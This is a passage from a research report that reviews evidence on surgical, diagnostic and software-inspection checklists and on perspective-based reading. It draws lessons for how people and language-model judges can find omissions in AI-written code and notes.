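| Norwegian stepped-wedge trial | 19.9 and 11.5 per cent | 1.6 and 1.0 per cent (not significant) |
| Indian randomised trial | 52 and 46 per cent (not significant) | 10 and 5.7 per cent |
| Israeli before-and-after study of orthopaedic surgery | 25.9 and 18.9 per cent | 0.8 and 2.7 per cent |

The evidence from India is weaker than it looks in the review, which gives a P value of 0.004 for the difference in deaths. If the two groups were about the same size, the death rates imply a value nearer 0.04. The Norwegian result is stronger, but its pattern of complications is puzzling. Pneumonia halved in Norway and wound infections did not fall significantly, whereas in the eight hospitals of the 2009 study, wound infections fell significantly and pneumonia did not. The antibiotic item should mainly affect wound infections, so its effect cannot explain both patterns.

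Of the 20 studies that measured complications, ten found a significant decrease and one found an increase. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. Many of the others were too small to detect a realistic benefit, so these counts do not mean the checklist usually fails. Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent comparison group, and many hospitals introduced teamwork training along with the checklist. In one British study with such a group, complications rose from 21.5 to 26.8 per cent where surgeons received training with the checklist and fell slightly in the comparison group.

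de Jager and colleagues also report that deaths fell significantly only in studies from developing countries, which would make sense if hospitals there had more omissions to prevent. Their country-by-country account of the 2009 study needs caution, though. It assigns one set of results to Jordan, for example, but Haynes and colleagues list the hospital concerned as one in a high-income country.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions across Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The surgical death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals began introducing the checklist, by 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general change in hospital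 care a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

### Why the measures disagree

A checklist can prevent a death only if it makes someone carry out a step they would otherwise have missed, and that step prevents a complication that would have killed the patient. The effect usually shrinks at each stage.

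Suppose, in an invented example, that teams miss a safety step in 20 per cent of operations, and a checklist halves this to 10 per cent. Patients have a 5 per cent risk of a complication when the team carries out the step and 8 per cent when it doesn't, and one complication in ten is fatal. The results for 10,000 operations would be:

| Measure | Without the checklist | With the checklist | Operations needed in each group to detect the change |
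|---|---|---|---|
| Missed steps | 2,000 | 1,000 | About 200 |
| Complications | 560 | 530 | About 90,000 |
| Deaths | 56 | 53 | Nearly a million |

The last column uses the usual standards of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. A small trial of this checklist would very probably find fewer missed steps and no significant change in deaths, and both findings would be correct. Even the Ontario study, with more than 100,000 operations in each period, would have been too small to detect this effect on deaths.

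Chance can also distort results for rare outcomes. The Israeli study in the review covered 760 patients, and deaths appeared to triple after the checklist was introduced. If half the patients had surgery before the checklist and half after it, deaths rose from about three to ten. A few very sick patients could account for most of that rise, and complications fell at the same time, so it would be rash to blame the checklist.

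Counting missed steps is also an imperfect way to measure a checklist's effect. At one hospital in the 2009 study, staff carried out all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The team discussions may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often they happened. The improvement could also have come from the extra attention or from some other change at the hospital.

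At the hospital with the largest improvement, no patient received all six steps, before or after the checklist was introduced, because staff almost never recorded an assessment of the airway. But timely antibiotics rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and sponge counts rose from 0 to 92.4 per cent. A score that requires every step can hide large improvements in most of them. The same could happen with a score that counts an AI-written note as good only if it contains every item on a list.

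A count of missed steps gives every step equal weight, whether or not it protects patients. Death and complication rates show whether the steps matter, but many other factors affect those rates. Counting missed steps is more informative for judging whether a checklist reduces omissions, provided that someone other than the person ticking the boxes does the counting.

### Checklists for diagnosis

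Doctors can also get a diagnosis wrong because they never considered the right one, and a record of the conclusion will not show this. A reviewer of the chest-infection note, for instance, might want to know whether the doctor had considered a blood clot in the lung. Using a diagnostic checklist is more like reviewing a written conclusion than using a surgical checklist is, because the reviewer has to judge whether the reasoning covered enough possibilities.

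Some diagnostic checklists give general instructions, such as to consider alternatives or pause before deciding, while others list the possible causes of one symptom. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested both types on 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could order any of 30 tests.

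The researchers asked one group of students only for a final diagnosis. They told a second group to write down every diagnosis they considered, then rank them. A third group received the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| Help the students received | Correct final diagnoses | Average confidence, from 10 to 100 |
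|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| The same instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| The same instruction and a list without it | 43% | 68 |

The general instruction made little difference. The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, the students did slightly worse than those with no help, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. They were also more confident than the unaided students and spent longer on each case.

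Students were more likely to consider the right diagnosis when they had a list that contained it. With such a list, their notes included the right diagnosis in 89 per cent of cases. With only the general instruction, they wrote down fewer than four diagnoses on average and included the right one in 69 per cent of cases. Some students also considered the right diagnosis and then rejected it, and a list of possibilities offers less protection against that mistake.

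On these figures, a list would raise average accuracy above that of students with no help if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. Most sensible lists would probably do that. But accuracy would still fall in the cases a list fails to cover, which are likely to involve unusual diseases. The students were in their fourth year of training, and the cases were fairly typical examples of each disease. Experienced doctors might gain less from a list of diagnoses they already know.

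Other research gives mixed results. Kämmer and colleagues report that earlier studies had not found that general checklists substantially reduced errors, but that lists of specific diagnoses had helped with difficult cases. The systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology. In one, experts used a checklist to verify a diagnosis, which is very similar to reviewing someone's conclusion. Another study in the review found that a symptom checklist had no advantage over usual care.

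A trial published in August 2026 shows that even specific checklist items may not be enough. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) asked 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to read the same ten electrocardiograms, or tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Five of the tracings showed signs of a risk of sudden death. The researchers gave 17 randomly chosen doctors a checklist of ten warning signs, and the others read the tracings as usual.

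The doctors with the checklist recognised 72.5 per cent of the dangerous tracings, compared with 79.2 per cent for those without it. They correctly classified 83.3 per cent of the tracings without a risk of sudden death, compared with 79.8 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect only a difference in accuracy of about 15 percentage points or more.

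Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not help when the reader lacks the expertise to answer its items. A doctor who is unsure how to measure the relevant part of a tracing will still be unsure when it appears on a list. The design of the list may have contributed too. One of the five dangerous tracings showed frequent extra heartbeats, which the list did not include. A "yes" to the first item was reassuring, but a "yes" to any of the other nine was a warning, so a hurried reader could easily misread the ticks.

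## Checklist-based reading of software

Software inspection is closer to reviewing AI output than flying or surgery is, because inspectors read something another person wrote and look for faults in it. IBM had used the method for several years before Michael Fagan published it in 1976. Many of the faults are omissions. For example, a program may have no code to handle a failed payment, even though every line in it is correct.

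### Fagan's inspections

In Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, teams inspect a program at fixed points, mainly when the detailed design is complete and again when the code first compiles without errors. He recommends a team of four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, with the moderator preferably from an unrelated project.

After a group overview, each member studied the material alone, using checklists of clues to common errors and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found most often. The team then met for up to two hours at a time. One person, usually the coder, explained in his own words how he would implement the design, covering every branch, while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded the type and severity of each error, but the team left the solutions for later. Afterwards, the designer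 or coder fixed the errors, and the moderator confirmed that everything was resolved.

Fagan included checklists because, in his experience, people had to be taught or prompted to find errors. He suggested that a team start by inspecting a typical piece of work, sorting the errors by type and noting the clues that revealed each type. The team could then turn the clues into questions and revise the questions as it learned more. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site using the method to adapt the checklists to its own work. O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, an extract from the programming manual *Code Complete*, also describes checklists as a way to focus reviewers on areas that have caused problems before.

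Fagan thought inspectors found most errors in the meeting and used preparation mainly to understand the material. Later research contradicted this. According to Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007), inspectors detect most defects while preparing, and meetings mainly consolidate what they have found. If so, a checklist's value depends largely on how well one person can use it alone.

### Missing, wrong or extra

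Fagan's teams also recorded whether each error was something missing, wrong or extra. Of his 19 sample questions about the logic of a design, 14 were about missing items, 4 about wrong items and 1 about extra items. When the insurer Aetna inspected a program of about 4,400 statements, most of the logic errors were also omissions rather than incorrect design.

The categories can overlap. One of Fagan's sample reports lists a design's failure to allow for a full stop in a surname as "wrong", but a reviewer could just as reasonably call it a missing case. At least one later inspection programme marked defects as omissions, wrong or extra on its paper forms but left the category out of its database.

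The Aetna inspections found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements that anyone had discovered by the end of six months' use, or 82 per cent. That total excludes errors that nobody had yet found. A missing response to a rare event could easily go unnoticed for longer than six months, so the 82 per cent figure may be too high for omissions in particular.

Fagan's results also don't show how much the checklist contributed. In another project, he compared inspected code with code reviewed in a walk-through, a less formal group discussion. The inspected code had 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines during later testing. But the inspections also had trained moderators, assigned roles and systematic follow-up, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

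### What a useful question names

Suppose, in an invented example, that an online shop uses this code to refund a customer:

```
payment = find_payment(order)
result = bank.send(payment.card, payment.amount)
order.status = "refunded"
email_customer(order)
```

The bank's documentation lists three possible results: paid, declined and timed out. The code stores the result but never looks at it. If the bank declines the payment, the shop still marks the order as refunded and emails the customer to confirm it. A reviewer could ask three different questions about this code:

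| Question | What the reviewer has to do | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error handling adequate? | Decide what could go wrong and what would be adequate | "Yes", if no failure comes to mind |
| Does the code send the right amount to the right card? | Read the second line | "Yes", correctly |
| Which line handles each result that the bank can return? | List the three results and look for a line for each | Nothing handles "declined" or "timed out" |

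The question about the amount and card is precise and worth asking, but it concerns text that is present, so answering it correctly doesn't help the reviewer find the gap. The question about the bank's results amounts to three closed checks, one for each result. The reviewer has to give a specific answer, like a pilot who must state the flap setting instead of saying "checked".

To use that question, the reviewer needs the bank's documentation as the reference standard. Finding a line for each result shows only that some handling exists. A line that detects a timeout and does nothing would pass, so the reviewer also needs to ask what happens next. After a timeout, for instance, the bank may already have paid, and a simple retry could pay the customer twice. The question would also miss gaps unrelated to the bank's results. These four lines don't stop someone from refunding the same order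 twice, and a reviewer would need a separate question to notice that.

Fagan's sample questions vary in the same way. One asks whether the program checks every value a keyword can take, which gives the reviewer a set of items to look for. Another asks whether each branch leads to the correct place, which concerns branches that are present. A third asks whether inserted code contains everything required. This question is about omissions, but it is hard to answer unless the reviewer already knows what is required.

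The argument for naming what must exist is based on how people search. The experiments described below compared having a checklist with not having one, not different wordings of the same question.

### A test with 70 developers

An experiment published in 2022 compared ad hoc reading with two kinds of checklist. The researchers registered their design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They recruited 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and randomly assigned each to one of the three methods.

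Every developer reviewed the same three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The plain checklist had 18 questions taken from *Code Complete*. The guided checklist had the same questions, but the review software presented them step by step for each part of the program, highlighted the relevant code and made the developer tick each item before continuing. Some earlier studies, but not all, had found that reviewers did better with a procedure to follow than with a checklist alone.

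The researchers made sure that at least one question on the checklist related to each defect, without revealing where the defect was. No one can guarantee such complete coverage in ordinary work. The experiment therefore tested whether developers could use a suitable checklist, but not whether a standing checklist would contain the questions they needed.

The average shares of defects found were low with every method:

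| Change under review | Ad hoc reading | Plain checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large, with 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large, with 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

On each change, at least half of the developers in every group found no defects. The percentages for the ten-defect change imply that the ad hoc group found about three defects in total and the plain-checklist group about eight. One or two unusually good reviewers could have produced most of that difference.

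The plain checklist also seemed to make reviewers more efficient on the ten-defect change. Its users found about 1.8 more defects per hour than the ad hoc group, but the interval around this estimate ran from slightly below zero to 3.8. The researchers made many comparisons and treated some results as significant at a threshold of 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05, so a few apparent benefits could be due to chance.

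The guided checklist did best on the small change, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for reported mental effort, stress, review time and hours already worked that day. Its users averaged about 82 minutes to review all three changes, compared with 51 for the ad hoc group, but found almost the same share of defects. The researchers suspected that the fixed sequence became a burden on longer reviews because developers could not adapt it to the way they worked.

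The researchers had expected checklists to help by reducing reviewers' cognitive load, the demand on their working memory. Developers rated this load from 1 to 7 after each review. On the ten-defect change, the average was 4.7 with the plain checklist and 5.3 with ad hoc reading. On the small change, however, developers who reported a higher load found more defects. The researchers suggest that finding defects takes mental effort, so reducing the load does not necessarily improve the review.

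They did not claim a strong relationship between the type of guidance and how well developers performed. Detection was so poor in all the groups that there was little variation to analyse, and they had to drop their planned test of whether lower cognitive load explained any benefit. More than 70 per cent of the developers did not regularly review code, and over half had worked a full day before taking part. On both large changes, the developers answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions correctly. Like the paediatricians reading heart tracings, they may have lacked the understanding needed to answer the items on the list. Experienced reviewers who know the program might benefit more from the list, or might not need it.

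The results also don't separate missing code from wrong code, so the totals don't show whether checklists help reviewers find omissions, even though the experiment had a proper comparison group.

### Student reviewers in Munich

*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026) found a somewhat larger difference in favour of checklists among student programmers, but the result is less certain than it first appears. The study analysed 622 reviews by 168 students in an introductory Java course at LMU Munich. In each round, the students reviewed each other's homework with automated test results, a model solution, a checklist or no support, assigned at random.

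For four assignments, automated tests could establish whether a submission really worked. The table counts a submission as flagged if the reviewer gave it less than full marks for correctness:

| Support | Faulty submissions flagged | Correct submissions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 89 (33%) | 5 of 74 (7%) |
| Test results | 15 of 39 (38%) | 1 of 43 (2%) |
| Model solution | 36 of 121 (30%) | 10 of 95 (11%) |
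| Checklist | 30 of 67 (45%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Students with a checklist had the highest detection rate, but they still approved more than half of the faulty submissions. Their advantage over students without support could be due to chance, and Strickroth found no significant overall difference between the four conditions. He also treated all the reviews as independent although many came from the same students, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

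The groups also reviewed different mixes of assignments. Nobody had a checklist for the first assignment, which accounted for nearly half of the unsupported reviews. A later assignment on collections of data accounted for 30 per cent of the checklist reviews and 14 per cent of the unsupported ones. Many submissions for that assignment sorted items in the wrong order or lacked required methods (named blocks of code). If those faults were easier to see than the faults in the first assignment, the checklist would appear more effective than it was.

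The checklists combined general items with items for the particular assignment. In one assignment, students wrote code to validate ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. One item read that the validity checks "are correct and cover all cases". This item covers wrong and missing checks, but it doesn't list the cases, so a student who hadn't thought of one could still agree. Listing the cases separately would have helped reviewers more, but it would also have revealed much of the answer.

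Students took a median of 286 seconds with a checklist and 169 seconds without support. The extra time is consistent with closer reading, but they must have spent some of it reading the checklist. Average confidence was slightly lower with a checklist (3.59 out of 4, against 3.70), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Students approved about 60 per cent of the faulty submissions even on the assignment where they saw the results of tests of what the program did. Strickroth suggests that some students may have misunderstood the results, distrusted them or considered the work good enough. In 35 reviews, students downloaded the files, which allowed them to run the code themselves. They flagged 71 per cent of the faulty submissions in those reviews, compared with 32 per cent in the others. The students who downloaded the files may have been more capable or more careful, so this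 doesn't prove that running the code helped.

The study mentions the missing methods but does not report how many reviewers noticed them, and it does not otherwise separate missing code from wrong code. Its totals therefore cannot show whether checklists helped students find omissions. It is also unknown whether any students had used AI to write the homework under review.

### Checklists for code written by AI

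No published experiment appears to have compared people reviewing AI-written code with and without a checklist, but practitioners have begun to write such checklists. The sources in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners say about code review, include one presented as covering problems in AI-written code that standard reviews miss.

*AIRA* (2026) presents a more formal list for inspecting AI-written code. Reviewers mark each requirement as "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and record the file and line of any failure. "Unknown" is useful when something seems to be missing, because a reviewer who finds no code for handling a failed payment in one file may not know whether another file contains it. Under the instructions, "unknown" does not mean safe, and reviewers should treat it as a provisional failure on the most critical checks until someone has run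 the program to find out.

*AIRA* tested its checklist on code from public projects. Its strictest comparison covered 1,910 files from 135 projects attributed to AI and 279 written by people. This comparison can show whether certain faults are more common in AI-written code, but it did not test whether the checklist helps reviewers find more of them.

A checklist for AI-written code can also focus on the code that is present. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), developers judged the quality of AI-written solutions under set categories. The items on structure include whether the formatting makes the code easy to read and whether the comments seem automatically generated. These are reasonable questions about maintaining a program, but a reviewer answering them would not find the two cases missing from the refund code.

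AI systems have produced very similar gaps. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) cites a study by Li and Wang in which 62 per cent of the code written by GPT-4 misused an API, the interface through which a program uses other software. In one common pattern, the code created a file without allowing for cases where the file already existed or its folder did not. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems, but a reviewer could look for this kind of gap by asking about each way creating a file can fail.

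Automated tests cannot fully replace such questions. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) took changes that people had made to open-source programs, replaced them with AI-written versions, ran the programs' tests and then inspected 212 changes by hand. In some cases, the AI model had changed nothing. According to the study, a model's failure to add a feature or fix a bug may go unnoticed because the relevant tests are missing too. A reviewer who asked which lines implemented the requested feature would notice an empty change.

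A reading checklist can help only if someone reads the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed about 500 researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. About 53 per cent mentioned running it to see whether it worked, 19 per cent mentioned reading it, and 3 per cent mentioned using a set of tests. Some may have read the code without saying so. Running the refund code on an ordinary order would produce a successful payment and an accurate email, but it would not reveal that the code cannot handle a declined payment or a timeout.

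## Reading from a scenario or a user's perspective

A checklist gives reviewers questions but rarely explains how to find the answers. Scenario-based reading also gives each reviewer a procedure for finding them. In perspective-based reading, one form of it, the reviewer starts the work a future user would do with the document and gets stuck where something is missing.

### One requirement, three readers

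Suppose a public library is ordering new software. Its requirements document includes this passage: "A member may reserve a book that is on loan. When the book comes back, the system emails the member, who has three days to collect it." The passage is clear and contains nothing false.

One reviewer reads the passage as a tester and writes test cases, each with a situation and an expected result. In one case, a member gets the email on Monday and comes in on Wednesday, so the system should lend her the book. In another, she gets the email on Monday but hasn't come in by Friday. The tester can't fill in the expected result, because the passage doesn't specify what happens to an uncollected book.

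A second reviewer, in the role of designer, sketches the states a book can be in ("on loan", "on hold" and "available") and draws an arrow for each change of state. One arrow leads into "on hold" when the book comes back, and another leads out when the member collects it. The passage doesn't say what happens to a book that nobody collects, so the designer can't draw an arrow for that case. The design also has to store reservations, and the passage doesn't say whether a book can have one reservation or a queue of them.

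Another reviewer writes an account of ordinary use as a library member. The member reserves a novel, leaves for a week's holiday and reads the email at the airport. She wants to get more time or, failing that, let someone else have the book. The passage provides no way to do either.

The tester and the designer both found that the rule about uncollected books was missing. Only the designer noticed the question about queues, and only the member noticed that nobody can cancel a reservation. Reading from several roles could therefore reveal more of the possible gaps than reading from one.

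A tester does not always get stuck, though. He might assume that an uncollected book goes back on the shelf, write that down as the expected result and move on without realising that he invented the rule. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues give testers five questions to ask while writing each test, some of which guard against such assumptions. One asks whether the tester has all the information needed to identify the item under test and the criteria for testing it. Another asks whether a programmer could interpret the requirement differently. The others cover contradictory requirements, correct values and units, and whether the requirement makes sense given the system's general description.

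Every reader can also miss a gap because no one's task depends on the missing item. If the law required the library to delete old borrowing records, the three reviewers could finish their work without needing that rule. A set of perspectives has limited coverage, as a checklist does, so somebody has to think of including the perspective of a person responsible for privacy.

### Scenarios built on defects, roles and uses

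In defect-based reading, each reviewer looks for one class of defect instead of taking a role. Porter, Votta and Basili used three such scenarios in an experiment published in 1995. One covered inconsistent data types, another safety properties, and the third ambiguous or missing information, so looking for omissions was part of one reader's job.

In usage-based reading, reviewers receive descriptions of how people will use the finished product, ranked by importance, and trace them through the document in that order. A reviewer of the library software might begin with "reserve a popular book" and leave "change the email address" for later. These reviewers don't have to build anything, but they too get stuck where a step is missing. Following the ranking focuses their time on the gaps that would matter most to users.

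In Porter, Votta and Basili's study, readers inspected requirements that were written in a formal notation and described systems that respond to events. According to Basili and colleagues' summary, readers using defect-based scenarios did about 35 per cent better than those using ad hoc or checklist-based reading, and checklists were no better than ad hoc reading. The scenarios helped readers focus on their assigned class of defect without making them worse at finding others. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to assign one reviewer to look for missing information, because that focus could easily have made the reviewer miss other defects.

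Later experiments gave mixed results. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) cites some with students and professionals that favoured defect-based reading, and two with students that did not. The researchers who ran those two thought their students lacked experience of the subject and had too much to learn at once. A meta-analysis of the five experiments found an overall advantage for defect-based reading, but the size of the effect was very uncertain.

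Scenarios do not always help. Laitenberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which students followed scenarios about particular elements of a system, such as its inputs, files and outputs. These students found fewer defects on average than students reading ad hoc, although differences in experience may have biased the comparison.

### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve took part in a pilot study in November 1994, and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. They read requirements for a cash machine and a parking garage, which the researchers called generic, and requirements from NASA's own flight dynamics work. The researchers had planted errors in all the documents.

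On the first day, the developers used NASA's usual technique, which relied on a collection of issues that had needed clarification in the past. Two days later, each developer learned one perspective (designer, tester or user) and applied it to two other documents. The researchers also simulated teams of three by combining the defects that individual readers had found. Each perspective-based team had one reader from each role, but its members never met.

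The table shows the average percentage of defects found:

| Run and documents | Individuals, usual technique | Individuals, perspective | Simulated teams, usual technique | Simulated teams, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| 1995, generic | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

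In 1995, the simulated teams with assigned perspectives did significantly better on both kinds of document. Among individuals, the only significant improvement was on the generic documents in 1995. Detection on the NASA documents was much higher in 1995 with either technique, probably because the researchers had shortened the documents and added training before each review.

Everyone used the usual technique first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had just learned a perspective might not be able to stop using it. They acknowledge that they had no group that kept using the usual technique on the second day, which would have shown how much people improved through practice alone.

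The experiment doesn't show whether perspectives helped with omissions in particular, because its main measure counted all the planted defects together. The comparison was also with NASA's own technique, not with a standard checklist.

### Sixty developers at Bosch

Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspectives with a checklist during training courses at Bosch Telecom in Germany in 1998. They ran the comparison three times, each with 20 different developers. Every developer read one piece of code with a checklist and another with a perspective. Half began with the checklist and half with the perspective, so practice was less likely to favour one technique than it was at NASA.

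The two perspectives were those of a code analyst and a tester. The code analyst wrote a description of what each function did and compared it with the specification. The tester devised test cases, worked through the code mentally with each one, and compared the result with the specification. The analyst could therefore find a missing behaviour by noticing that the specification included something the description did not, and the tester could find one when a test did not produce the required result.

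The researchers paired the developers and counted the different defects that each pair had found before meeting. On average, pairs found between 58 and 78 per cent of the defects, depending on the run and the technique. They found more with perspectives in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, calculated from the published effect sizes and standard deviations. The middle difference could easily have been due to chance, but the combined result was highly significant.

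Developers took longer with perspective-based reading than with the checklist in the first two runs, averaging 146 minutes against 115 in the first and 133 against 119 in the second. In the third run they were faster with a perspective, averaging 151 minutes against 168. Only the difference in the first run was statistically significant. Over the three runs together, pairs using perspectives spent significantly less time per defect found, and their meetings were also more efficient.

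The developers tended to report that they understood the code better when they read from a perspective, but few thought the method was easier. Of the 60 developers, 34 chose the checklist as the easiest technique to use, 11 chose perspectives and 13 chose their everyday way of reading.

These results are strong evidence for the two procedures as a package, but it is unclear which part helped. The checklist had 27 general questions drawn from existing lists and books about the C programming language. The six that Laitenberger and colleagues print as examples concern variables, arrays and constants. Some could reveal a missing declaration or starting value, but none requires the reader to check the specification for behaviour that the code lacks. Everyone had a copy of the specification, but only the perspectives, as described, required a systematic comparison with it. A checklist with an item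 for each behaviour in the specification would have been a tougher comparison.

The main results don't separate omissions from other defects. Across all the pairs, readers using perspectives found every defect in three of the six pieces of code and all but one in each of the others. The researchers saw no pattern in the types of defect missed, but they had little chance of seeing one with only three missed defects.

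### Omissions in the Brazilian replications

Two experiments in Brazil, reported in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004), provide the most direct evidence about omissions. They repeated the generic part of the NASA experiment with 18 undergraduates at each of two universities, using the cash-machine and parking-garage documents but replacing NASA's usual technique with a checklist. Two of the researchers, Basili and Shull, had also worked on the original experiment.

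Overall, the students found 11.7 per cent of the defects with the checklist and 13.8 per cent with a perspective, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simulated teams did not do significantly better with perspectives in either replication. The two methods differed more on omissions than on defects overall.

Fabbri and colleagues counted a find each time one student detected one defect. Their published percentages imply the following totals for the two replications combined:

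| Type of defect and document | Finds with checklist | Finds with perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, cash machine | 11 of a possible 252 (4.4%) | 17 of 252 (6.7%) |
| Omissions, parking garage | 23 of 216 (10.6%) | 40 of 216 (18.5%) |
| Other defects, cash machine | 47 of 414 (11.4%) | 63 of 414 (15.2%) |
| Other defects, parking garage | 62 of 360 (17.2%) | 50 of 360 (13.9%) |

Students made 27 more finds with perspectives than with the checklist, and 23 of these were omissions. The detection rate for omissions rose from 7.3 to 12.2 per cent, while the rate for everything else hardly changed (14.1 against 14.6 per cent). This fits the idea that building something from a document helps readers notice what it lacks. On the parking-garage document, students with perspectives found more omissions but fewer other defects, mainly because they noticed only about half as many contradictions.

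The difference is suggestive, but Fabbri and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance. Each student contributed several finds, so a few good readers could have strongly influenced the result. Everyone also used the checklist first, just as everyone at NASA had used the usual technique first. Practice alone would probably have helped the students find other defects too, but it might have helped more with omissions.

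Fabbri and colleagues noted that reading from perspectives was considerably better at finding omissions in the parking-garage document, but in their summary of the results by type, they described the two techniques as apparently equally suitable for finding omissions.

One reason for caution is that the students as a group did not find a wider range of omissions when they used perspectives. With 18 reviewers per document, they found 15 of the 26 omissions in the two documents with the checklist and 15 with perspectives. On average, more students found each omission when they used a perspective, which could still help an organisation that has only one or two reviewers.

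Detection rates were very low even when the students read from an assigned perspective. They were reading in English, although their first language was Portuguese, and most had little experience of their assigned role. Many also found the parking garage unfamiliar because few garages in Brazil worked like the one in the document. The comparison between techniques is more informative than the rates.

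### Why the results differ

A common explanation for the mixed results is that perspectives help teams more than individuals, because readers in different roles find different defects. The NASA figures offer limited support for this, because a team can improve when each member finds more defects, even if their different roles don't lead them to different defects.

The 1995 results for the generic documents show how much a team could gain from better individual reading. Suppose every defect was equally easy to find and three readers duplicated each other's finds only by chance. A reader who finds 24.6 per cent of the defects misses 75.4 per cent, so three together would miss 0.754³, or about 43 per cent, and find 57 per cent. Three readers who each find 32.1 per cent would together find about 69 per cent. Better individual reading would therefore explain about 12 of the roughly 14 percentage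 points that the simulated teams gained.

The same calculation leaves one to three points unexplained in each of the four NASA comparisons. Variety among the roles may explain those points, but in the 1995 generic results, most of the team improvement could have come from individuals reading better.

Any three groups of readers will find somewhat different defects, even if they all use the same checklist, so diagrams of which role found which defect can make the roles seem to matter more than they do. In the 1995 run at NASA, designers reading the cash-machine document found 11 defects, including two that no tester or user found. Fabbri and colleagues saw similar patterns and suggested that the perspectives complemented each other, but noted that Regnell and colleagues had concluded the opposite. To show that the roles matter, researchers need to compare how much the defects found by readers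 in different roles overlap with how much those found by readers in the same role do.

The quality of the checklist used for comparison probably matters more than these studies can show. Bosch's general questions about C code were a weak test of how well a checklist can catch omissions, and the NASA comparison did not use a standard checklist. None of the three studies compared reading from a perspective with using a list of closed checks drawn from the document's reference standard.

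Experience and familiarity are another common explanation. Experienced NASA developers were more likely to return to their old habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." Several were especially tempted to do this with NASA's own documents, on which perspectives helped individuals little. But years of experience in the assigned role were only weakly related to performance, both at NASA and in Brazil.

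But familiarity alone cannot explain the results. The Bosch developers were mostly experienced programmers reading code from their own company, and they still benefited from reading with perspectives. The Brazilian students gained more overall on the cash machine, which they knew, than on the parking garage, which many of them didn't know, but for omissions alone they gained more on the parking garage.

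Whether reviewers followed the technique may help explain the difference between NASA and Bosch. Laitenberger and colleagues collected the descriptions and test cases that developers had written and confirmed that the developers had used their assigned perspective. Basili and colleagues had no comparable check and worried that some of their readers had ignored the technique. Unlike a tick on a checklist, a set of test cases shows that the reviewer did at least some of the work. It doesn't show that the reviewer did it well, and it wouldn't reveal that a tester had invented a rule for uncollected books.

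### Giving reviewers of AI output a job

The readers at NASA, Bosch and the Brazilian universities all reviewed conventional software documents, so applying their results to AI output requires some guesswork. The chest-infection note from the start of the report shows how this kind of reading might work on AI output.

A pharmacist dispensing the clarithromycin would look for the patient's allergies and find that the note doesn't mention them. A good pharmacist would also see the simvastatin and recognise the interaction. A receptionist asked to book the follow-up call would have no date to enter. Together they could find three of the four gaps without listening to the recording.

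Neither would notice the missing "probably", because "chest infection" is a usable diagnosis. The pharmacist would see that the allergy information was missing but wouldn't learn that the patient had mentioned penicillin. Reading in a role therefore works best for finding gaps that stop someone from acting. It can't replace a comparison with the source when the document still seems plausible without the lost detail.

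An organisation could assign the same roles to language-model judges. Telling a model to "act as a pharmacist" would give it a role but no task. It would be closer to the Bosch procedure to have the model complete a dispensing record from the note alone, quote the words that support each entry, and leave an entry blank if it found none. A human reviewer could then look at the blanks and check the quotations. The quotations matter because a model might fill a gap with a plausible guess, as the tester in the library example could.

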